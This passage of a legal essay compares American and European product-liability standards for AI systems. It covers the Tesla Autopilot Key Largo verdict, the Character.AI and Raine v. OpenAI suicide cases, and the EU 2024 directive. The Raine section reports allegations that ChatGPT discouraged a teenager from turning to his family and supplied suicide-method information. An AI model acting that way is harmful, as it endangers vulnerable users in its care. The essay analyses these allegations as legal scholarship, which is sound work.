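| No warning or braking | The car detected the obstacles and did not respond | Tesla designed these features for vehicles ahead in the same lane, and no 2019 car would have prevented the crash |

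In June 2025 Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida ruled that a jury should decide the design claim. Her *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) explains that Florida plaintiffs can generally use the consumer expectations test, the risk-utility test or both. The choice mattered most for the third defect, because neither expert could name a car that would have stopped. This might have defeated the claim in a state that requires a reasonable alternative design, but in Florida the plaintiffs needed only to show that "a reasonable consumer in McGee's shoes" would have expected a warning or timely braking.

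The consumer expectations test also limited the evidence Tesla could use. A Tesla expert had tested a Mercedes, a Subaru and a Volvo to show that other 2019 cars could not have avoided the crash either. Bloom admitted the nighttime tests but excluded the daytime ones, in which the cars approached a target from behind at 25 miles per hour. The daytime tests didn't address the dispute, which was whether consumers would expect Autopilot to avoid a vehicle standing side-on, outside its lane, at night.

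### Proving what drivers expected

Cummings also gave an opinion on what consumers expected, based on Tesla's publicity. Tesla said in a 2016 commercial that "the person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons", and Elon Musk, its chief executive, said in 2017 that owners would be able to sleep in their moving cars in about two years. Bloom admitted the opinion, ruling that an expert can reliably testify that a product did not perform as a reasonable consumer would have expected.

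*Soule* bars expert testimony about what consumers expect in California when a product's minimum safety is within common knowledge. That seems the better rule for evidence about publicity. Jurors can watch a commercial and decide what it would lead people to expect, and an expert's endorsement may make the publicity seem more influential than it was. Expert testimony was more appropriate when Cummings explained how Autopilot worked and why force on a steering wheel is a poor measure of attention.

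There was no evidence that McGee had seen the commercial, and he did not think that Musk's statements had influenced his decision to buy the car. This doesn't defeat a claim under the test, which concerns an ordinary consumer's expectations rather than a particular consumer's. McGee testified that he knew the car was not self-driving and that it was his job to react to stop signs. But he also testified that he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" and believed it would stop for a parked car.

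The plaintiffs had a figure from a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, in which 47 of 675 drivers, or nearly 7 percent, thought that Autopilot meant the car could drive itself. If the sample was random, the true share was probably between 5 and 9 percent. The figure is useful on the question of warnings because it shows that Tesla had reason to know that some drivers misunderstood the name, and 7 percent is a lot of people when a company sells cars in large numbers.

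The survey arguably helps Tesla as evidence of what an ordinary consumer expects, since about 93 percent of the drivers did not give that answer. The drivers were also in Germany, where Tesla's publicity and the public discussion of it may have been different. More importantly, the result doesn't show how many drivers expected the car to brake for an obstacle. Someone can know that a car needs a driver and still expect it to brake, as McGee did.

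An independent American survey found much more confusion, though with a different question. In 2019 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, gave more than 2,000 drivers the names of five driver-assistance systems without identifying the manufacturers. Of those asked about "Autopilot", 48 percent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33 percent or fewer for each of the other names. This is better evidence that the name itself raised expectations. But even the institute didn't ask drivers about emergency braking, the expectation at issue in Key Largo.

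### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible. Insurance Journal reports that Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing the total to about $243 million. The verdict was the first by a federal jury over a fatal Autopilot crash. In February 2026 Bloom refused to overturn it, saying that the trial evidence "more than supports" the result.

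The verdict is weaker evidence about the consumer expectations test than its size suggests, because the jury could have held Tesla liable without relying mainly on what consumers expected. Bloom's order had described two tests for design defects, and the plaintiffs also argued that Tesla's warnings were inadequate.

Tesla has appealed to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which three other business groups joined, supports Tesla. It argues that ordinary consumers in 2019 would not have expected a car to restrict where they used Autopilot, watch them through a camera or brake for hazards outside its lane, because few cars did any of these things. Florida law also judges a design by the technology available when the product was made, whereas California jurors may use hindsight.

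The argument is plausible for location limits and cameras, which many buyers had probably never considered. It is weaker for braking, because Musk had made promises about it. In 2016 he said the car did not need to recognize an object, even "an alien spaceship", to know not to hit it. People who heard that could reasonably expect the car to brake for a parked SUV, whatever other manufacturers' cars did.

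A better argument in the Chamber's brief is that drivers who override the system by accelerating would not expect the car to take back control. About a minute before the crash, McGee's dashboard displayed an alert that cruise control would not brake. The plaintiffs replied that other parts of Autopilot were still working, and the two sides disputed whether pressing the accelerator had disabled emergency braking. A California judge might have considered these circumstances too technical for the consumer expectations test, as in *Soule*.

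The brief also warns of an "innovation tax", a broader version of Geistfeld's perfection tax. It argues that Tesla might have faced less liability if it had sold the car without driver assistance. Tesla could also have reduced its exposure by promising less. Federal safety regulators found the name "Autopilot" misleading and noted that other manufacturers generally used more cautious words such as "assist".

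Florida's attorney general also asked the appeals court to throw out the verdict or at least reduce the punitive damages, and Alabama and Georgia joined the request, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending. Its latest entry is from July 2026.

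### Whose expectations count when a bystander is hurt

Benavides and Angulo had not bought the Tesla or agreed to its terms. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* calls their case the first of its kind with a third-party victim. In an earlier trial over a fatal crash, the driver had been drinking, and the jury did not blame Tesla.

Under Bloom's order, the test is what a consumer in the driver's position would expect. This let the plaintiffs use Tesla's publicity, but it also let Tesla argue that its warnings had lowered expectations. It seems unfair to reduce a pedestrian's protection because of a dashboard warning the pedestrian could not see. Counting the pedestrian's own expectations, as the court did in *Demara*, would avoid this problem.

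But bystanders' expectations would not always help the injured person. Someone standing beside a road probably expects drivers to watch where they are going and may have no view about what the software should do if they don't. A jury could still find that pedestrians expect a car that has detected them to brake. That expectation would be easier to defend if such braking were common, but Tesla presented evidence that no 2019 car could have done so in these conditions.

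### Whether a chatbot is a product

A car is clearly a product, but a chatbot is software that generates text, and American courts have been reluctant to apply strict products liability to words. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia and eating a poisonous species. A federal appeals court held that products liability did not cover the ideas in the book. It distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools, and suggested that software might also count as a product.

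In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida applied a similar distinction to a chatbot. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide after months of conversations with characters on Character.AI, an app that lets users talk to fictional personalities. She sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google. In May 2025 the judge allowed most of her claims to proceed. The judge treated the app as a product to the extent that the claims concerned its design, such as a failure to confirm users' ages, rather than the ideas expressed in the conversations.

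The court ruled only that Garcia's allegations, if true, could support a claim, not that the app was defective or had caused the death. Garcia, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury applied either test for design defects.

The distinction between design and content makes the consumer expectations test harder to apply. People have clearer expectations about what a chatbot tells them than about how the company checks ages or trains its model. Plaintiffs can argue that the design made the harmful messages likely. But if courts require plaintiffs to identify a particular design feature, the test loses much of its advantage over the risk-utility test.

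Legislation could settle whether software is a product, as it has in the European Union. In the United States, the AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over the harm they cause.

### Expectations in *Raine v. OpenAI*

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in a California state court in August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine explicitly rely on the consumer expectations test. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had died by suicide that April. They allege that ChatGPT became his confidant, discouraged him from turning to his family and gave him information about suicide methods. They claim that an ordinary consumer would not expect a chatbot to treat a child this way. They also claim that the design's risks outweighed its benefits, so their case, unlike Harcourt's, does not depend on the consumer expectations test alone.

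OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In its November 2025 answer, the company said he had misused the product and broken its terms, which required parental consent for users under 18 and prohibited using it for self-harm. It also said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

The terms of use are a weak defense to the consumer expectations claim, because the test covers reasonably foreseeable uses as well as intended ones. A company can foresee that teenagers will use a popular chatbot without permission and that some will be suicidal. The referrals to help are stronger evidence for OpenAI, since they suggest the safeguards often worked. But they may also show that the system repeatedly detected a danger and let the conversation continue, much as Tesla's car repeatedly locked McGee out of Autopilot and then let him turn it back on.

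Under *Harcourt*'s reasoning, the Raines' best argument for using the test is that the alleged messages were an extreme failure. OpenAI could reply that judging the failure requires understanding how its safeguards work in long conversations, which is beyond everyday experience. If a judge agreed, the Raines could still use the risk-benefit test, under which OpenAI would have to justify its design once they proved that the design caused their son's death.

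## The European standard of the safety a person is entitled to expect

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) treats software as a product and makes liability for defective products strict. Under Article 7, any product is defective if it lacks the safety "that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. If a family like the Raines sued in Europe over a newly released chatbot, the court would therefore not have to decide whether software is a product or choose between two tests for design defects.

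A directive requires member states to change their own laws, so injured people will sue under national law. Governments have until December 9, 2026 to bring those laws into force, and they may not offer more or less protection except where the directive allows it. The new rules cover products that reach the market on or after that date, while older products stay under the previous directive, from 1985. The original wording, "after 9 December", would have left products released on the day itself under neither directive, and a correction in May 2026 fixed this. A chatbot released earlier could still come under the new rules after a major update, because the EU treats a substantially modified product as a new one.

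### Actual and entitled expectations

As Carnat explains in *The Notion of Defectiveness Applied to Autonomous Vehicles*, the 1985 directive already defined a defect as a lack of the safety a person is entitled to expect. It listed three circumstances for judges to consider: the product's presentation, its reasonably expected use, and the time it went into circulation. The 2024 directive lists nine, several of them written with software in mind. It also adds a reference to safety required by law, so a product that lacks a mandatory safety feature can now be defective even if nobody expected the feature.

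The word "entitled" separates this standard from the American consumer expectations test. An American jury starts from what ordinary consumers expect, while a European judge decides what they may rightly expect. The European Commission's 2022 draft, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495*, referred to the safety that "the public at large" may expect. The final Article 7 refers to "a person" instead, but this does not make the victim's own beliefs the standard. The directive's recitals, explanatory paragraphs that guide judges but are not themselves rules, still measure safety by what the public at large is entitled to expect.

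Nguyen (2026) writes in *The Applicability of Product Liability to Artificial Intelligence Systems* that the safety people are entitled to expect may match, exceed or fall below what they actually expect, and that they may be entitled to safety they have never thought about. In the English case *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), which applied the 1985 rules, the judge acted as "an informed representative of the public".

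This approach avoids several of the difficulties that arise in American law. A survey of what drivers think "Autopilot" means would be evidence at most, and users who got used to a chatbot's mistakes would not automatically lose protection. Bystanders are also covered, since anyone injured may claim and the public at large includes pedestrians. But the outcome depends heavily on the judge.

### What judges must consider in an AI case

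A product's presentation includes its labels and instructions, and presumably a name like "Autopilot". Warnings protect the maker less than they do in the United States. According to the European Union's recitals, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and a company cannot escape liability by listing every conceivable side effect. A notice that an AI assistant makes mistakes would therefore be a weak defense. Terms of use would be even weaker, because a contract cannot limit the maker's liability to an injured person.

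Judges must also consider reasonably foreseeable use, which covers some misuse. The recitals mention lapses of concentration and the predictable behavior of children. These resemble George McGee reaching for his phone and a teenager using a chatbot against its terms. The injured person's own fault can reduce or eliminate compensation, but a third party's fault cannot. If the car in the Key Largo crash was defective, Tesla would have owed Angulo and Benavides's family full compensation under the directive, not just a share, and could then have tried to recover part of it from McGee under national law.

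Another factor is the product's ability to keep learning after its release. Nguyen reports a concern that this factor could favor either side, because a court might expect users to understand that a learning product will change. The recitals, however, state that a manufacturer whose product can develop unexpected behavior should remain liable when that behavior causes harm.

The timing of the assessment has changed for similar reasons. Judges used to assess a product's safety as of the moment it went into circulation, but they now use the moment it left the manufacturer's control, if that came later. A developer that runs a chatbot on its own servers and can update it at will may keep control for as long as the chatbot exists.

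Three other factors depend more on the setting. Judges must consider the foreseeable effects of connected products, so the maker of a home assistant may have to allow for the heater or door lock it operates. They must take account of safety rules, including those on cybersecurity. They must also consider the specific needs of the intended users, which would matter for a chatbot sold to children or people with depression. Nguyen notes that the directive does not explain how to weigh those needs against the expectations of the general public.

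### Whether safeguards have to be perfect

The last factor concerns a product "whose very purpose is to prevent damage". Judges must consider any failure to fulfill that purpose, and the recitals give the example of a smoke alarm. On a strict reading, every harmful message a content filter missed would count as evidence of a defect, which comes close to Geistfeld's "perfection tax".

The text doesn't have to be read that way, because a failure is only one circumstance among several. The factor also applies only to products that exist to prevent damage. A general-purpose chatbot exists mainly to answer questions, so a built-in filter probably doesn't make it one. A company that sells filters separately is more exposed to liability. So is one that supplies emergency braking systems to carmakers, because the maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the whole product.

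The directive sets no acceptable failure rate, and even for those companies, judges can distinguish between kinds of failure. A smoke alarm that stays silent during a fire gave no warning when it was needed, while a filter that misses one harmful message may have stopped many others.

### Proving a defect in an opaque system

The EU directive counts software as a product whether it runs on the user's device or in the cloud, and its recitals give AI systems as an example. Information is not a product, so an e-book of the mushroom encyclopedia in *Winter* would fall outside the directive, but an app that used AI to identify mushrooms would be covered. A developer might argue that a wrong answer is only information, and the injured person could reply that the claim concerns the system that produced the answer. The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial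 activity, though a company that builds such software into its own product is liable for the result.

The injured person must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link. Two sets of rules make this easier. The first lets someone who presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible obtain relevant evidence from the company. Courts must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and they can protect trade secrets. They can also require the company to compile material into a new document and present it in an understandable form, which is useful when the evidence is a large set of test results.

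The second set consists of presumptions, which the company may rebut.

| What the injured person shows | What the court presumes | Possible AI example |
|---|---|---|
| The company failed to disclose relevant evidence as required | The product was defective | A developer withholds its tests of conversations about suicide |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective | A driving system lacks a braking function that the law requires |
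| An obvious malfunction caused the harm in foreseeable use | The product was defective | An automatic braking system accelerates toward a pedestrian |
| The product was defective, and such defects typically cause this kind of harm | The defect caused the harm | A defective dosing tool recommends too much of a drug, and the patient has an overdose |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, but a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both | Proof would require an explanation of a model's inner workings |

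The last presumption matters most for opaque systems. The European Union names machine learning as a source of excessive difficulty in proving a claim, and the injured person does not have to explain how the AI system works or why its features make proof harder. They need only show that a defect is likely, whereas many national courts normally require a high degree of probability. A developer that cannot explain its own model may then struggle to rebut the presumption.

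Presumptions are less helpful when the parties agree on the facts, such as an AI assistant's error rate. Whether the public is entitled to expect a lower rate is a judgment about safety that disclosure cannot settle.

### The defense for undiscoverable risks

A company can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. Izquierdo Grau, in *The Development Risks Defence in the Digital Age*, traces this defense to the debate that followed thalidomide, a drug sold in Germany from 1957 that caused malformations in about 4,000 babies. A 1976 draft of the first directive would have made manufacturers liable even for undiscoverable defects. Governments disagreed, so the final version, adopted in 1985, included the defense but let each country remove it. Spain, for example, removed it for medicines and food.

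The defense that a defect was undiscoverable is narrow. In a 1997 case against the United Kingdom, the EU's Court of Justice held that the defense depends on the most advanced accessible knowledge, regardless of what the manufacturer knew. Under the new directive, the relevant period includes all the time the product is under the manufacturer's control. If outside researchers publish a way to make a chatbot give dangerous instructions, its developer will find it hard to argue a month later that the same weakness was undiscoverable.

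AI developers might argue that nobody could have predicted a particular output. Izquierdo Grau replies that unpredictability is a known risk of AI, so a company that sells an unpredictable product should bear the consequences. This reply is persuasive as policy, and the recital on unexpected behavior supports it. The wording of the defense supports it less clearly, because a developer can know that a model will sometimes fail without being able to discover a specific defect. Izquierdo Grau also argues that self-driving cars are fairly predictable because they learn from the data of a whole fleet. This argument is weaker, because serious accidents may happen in situations the fleet has rarely met.

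The answer may differ by country because governments can keep existing laws that remove the defense, and can remove it for further categories of product if this is proportionate and serves the public interest. A country could use that second power to make AI developers liable for undiscoverable defects.

### Whether judges weigh risks against benefits

The best-known European ruling on the standard is *Boston Scientific* (2015), about pacemakers and implantable defibrillators. The manufacturer had warned that devices of certain types might fail, and German health insurers sued over the cost of replacing them. The Court of Justice held that judges could treat every device of such a type as defective, without proof that a particular patient's device was faulty. It reasoned that patients were entitled to an especially high level of safety because of what the devices were for and how vulnerable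 the patients were. It did not balance the devices' benefits against their risks.

The 2024 recitals adopt this reasoning. By analogy, tests showing that a medical AI system fails abnormally often might establish a defect even if nobody could explain the answer that injured a particular patient.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice has instead treated the weighing of risks and benefits as an essential part of the European standard for design defects. Nguyen cites its 2009 decision to that effect, which concerned airbags that had deployed incorrectly. In 2023, in a case about a broken hip implant, the court again weighed the seriousness and probability of the risks against the product's benefits. English judges have been less consistent. The High Court accepted such balancing in *Wilkes v DePuy* (2017), but the UK Supreme Court later endorsed considering all the circumstances without expressly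 approving the balancing of risks and benefits.

The 2024 directive doesn't say whether judges may do this, which Nguyen considers a missed opportunity. Judges can probably continue, since they must consider "all circumstances", but courts in different countries could reason differently about the same AI system.

### Carnat, Nguyen and the defenders of the standard

Carnat argues that the standard in the 1985 directive leads to unreasonably high expectations of autonomous vehicles. Companies promise that these cars will be safer than human drivers, so the public expects cars that almost never crash. Manufacturers then become liable for virtually every crash, and the cost delays a technology that could save lives.

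People aren't entitled to everything they expect, which partly answers Carnat's argument. Nguyen notes that courts do not require products to be free of risk, and a judge can reject a belief that came from hype. But the judge still needs some way to decide how many crashes are too many.

Carnat doesn't think that weighing risks and benefits provides a standard for the safety a person is entitled to expect, because after an accident someone can nearly always identify a design that would have avoided it. Comparing a self-driving car with a careful human driver is misleading because software and people make different mistakes. Comparing it with rival systems could leave only the safest system on the market free of defects. Under the new directive, however, the existence of a better product does not by itself make another one defective.

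Carnat would rely instead on harmonized technical standards, the detailed specifications that manufacturers can follow to show that they meet EU safety law. Regulators could base these standards on extensive testing before sale, and judges could treat them as a minimum. The 2024 directive partly follows this approach by presuming that a product is defective when it breaks mandatory safety rules. But it doesn't presume that a compliant product is safe, and standards may take years to cover a new kind of AI system.

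Nguyen argues that Australia's standard, borrowed mostly from the 1985 directive, is too vague for opaque products and may fail to protect people from obvious dangers. If everyone learns that automated cars have trouble at dusk, for example, a court might decide that passengers had accepted the risk. Nguyen would therefore keep the expectations test for simple designs and for AI systems covered by clear safety standards. For other complex designs, courts would compare the costs and benefits of a specific safer alternative.

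This would give judges a method, but it could bring back the American problem of proving that a safer design existed. The objection about obvious dangers is weaker in Europe than in Australia, now that the recitals limit the effect of warnings.

Nguyen reports two main replies from the standard's defenders. One is that the EU deliberately avoided a risk-utility test because it would favor producers. The other is that the European standard already lets judges consider costs and benefits, so they can reach sensible results without a second test. Defenders will find it hard to rely on both. Ignoring benefits gives injured people stronger protection but leaves Carnat's question about acceptable crash rates without a clear answer. If judges weigh benefits, as they do in Germany, they can answer it, and Nguyen's reform would largely make explicit what they already do.
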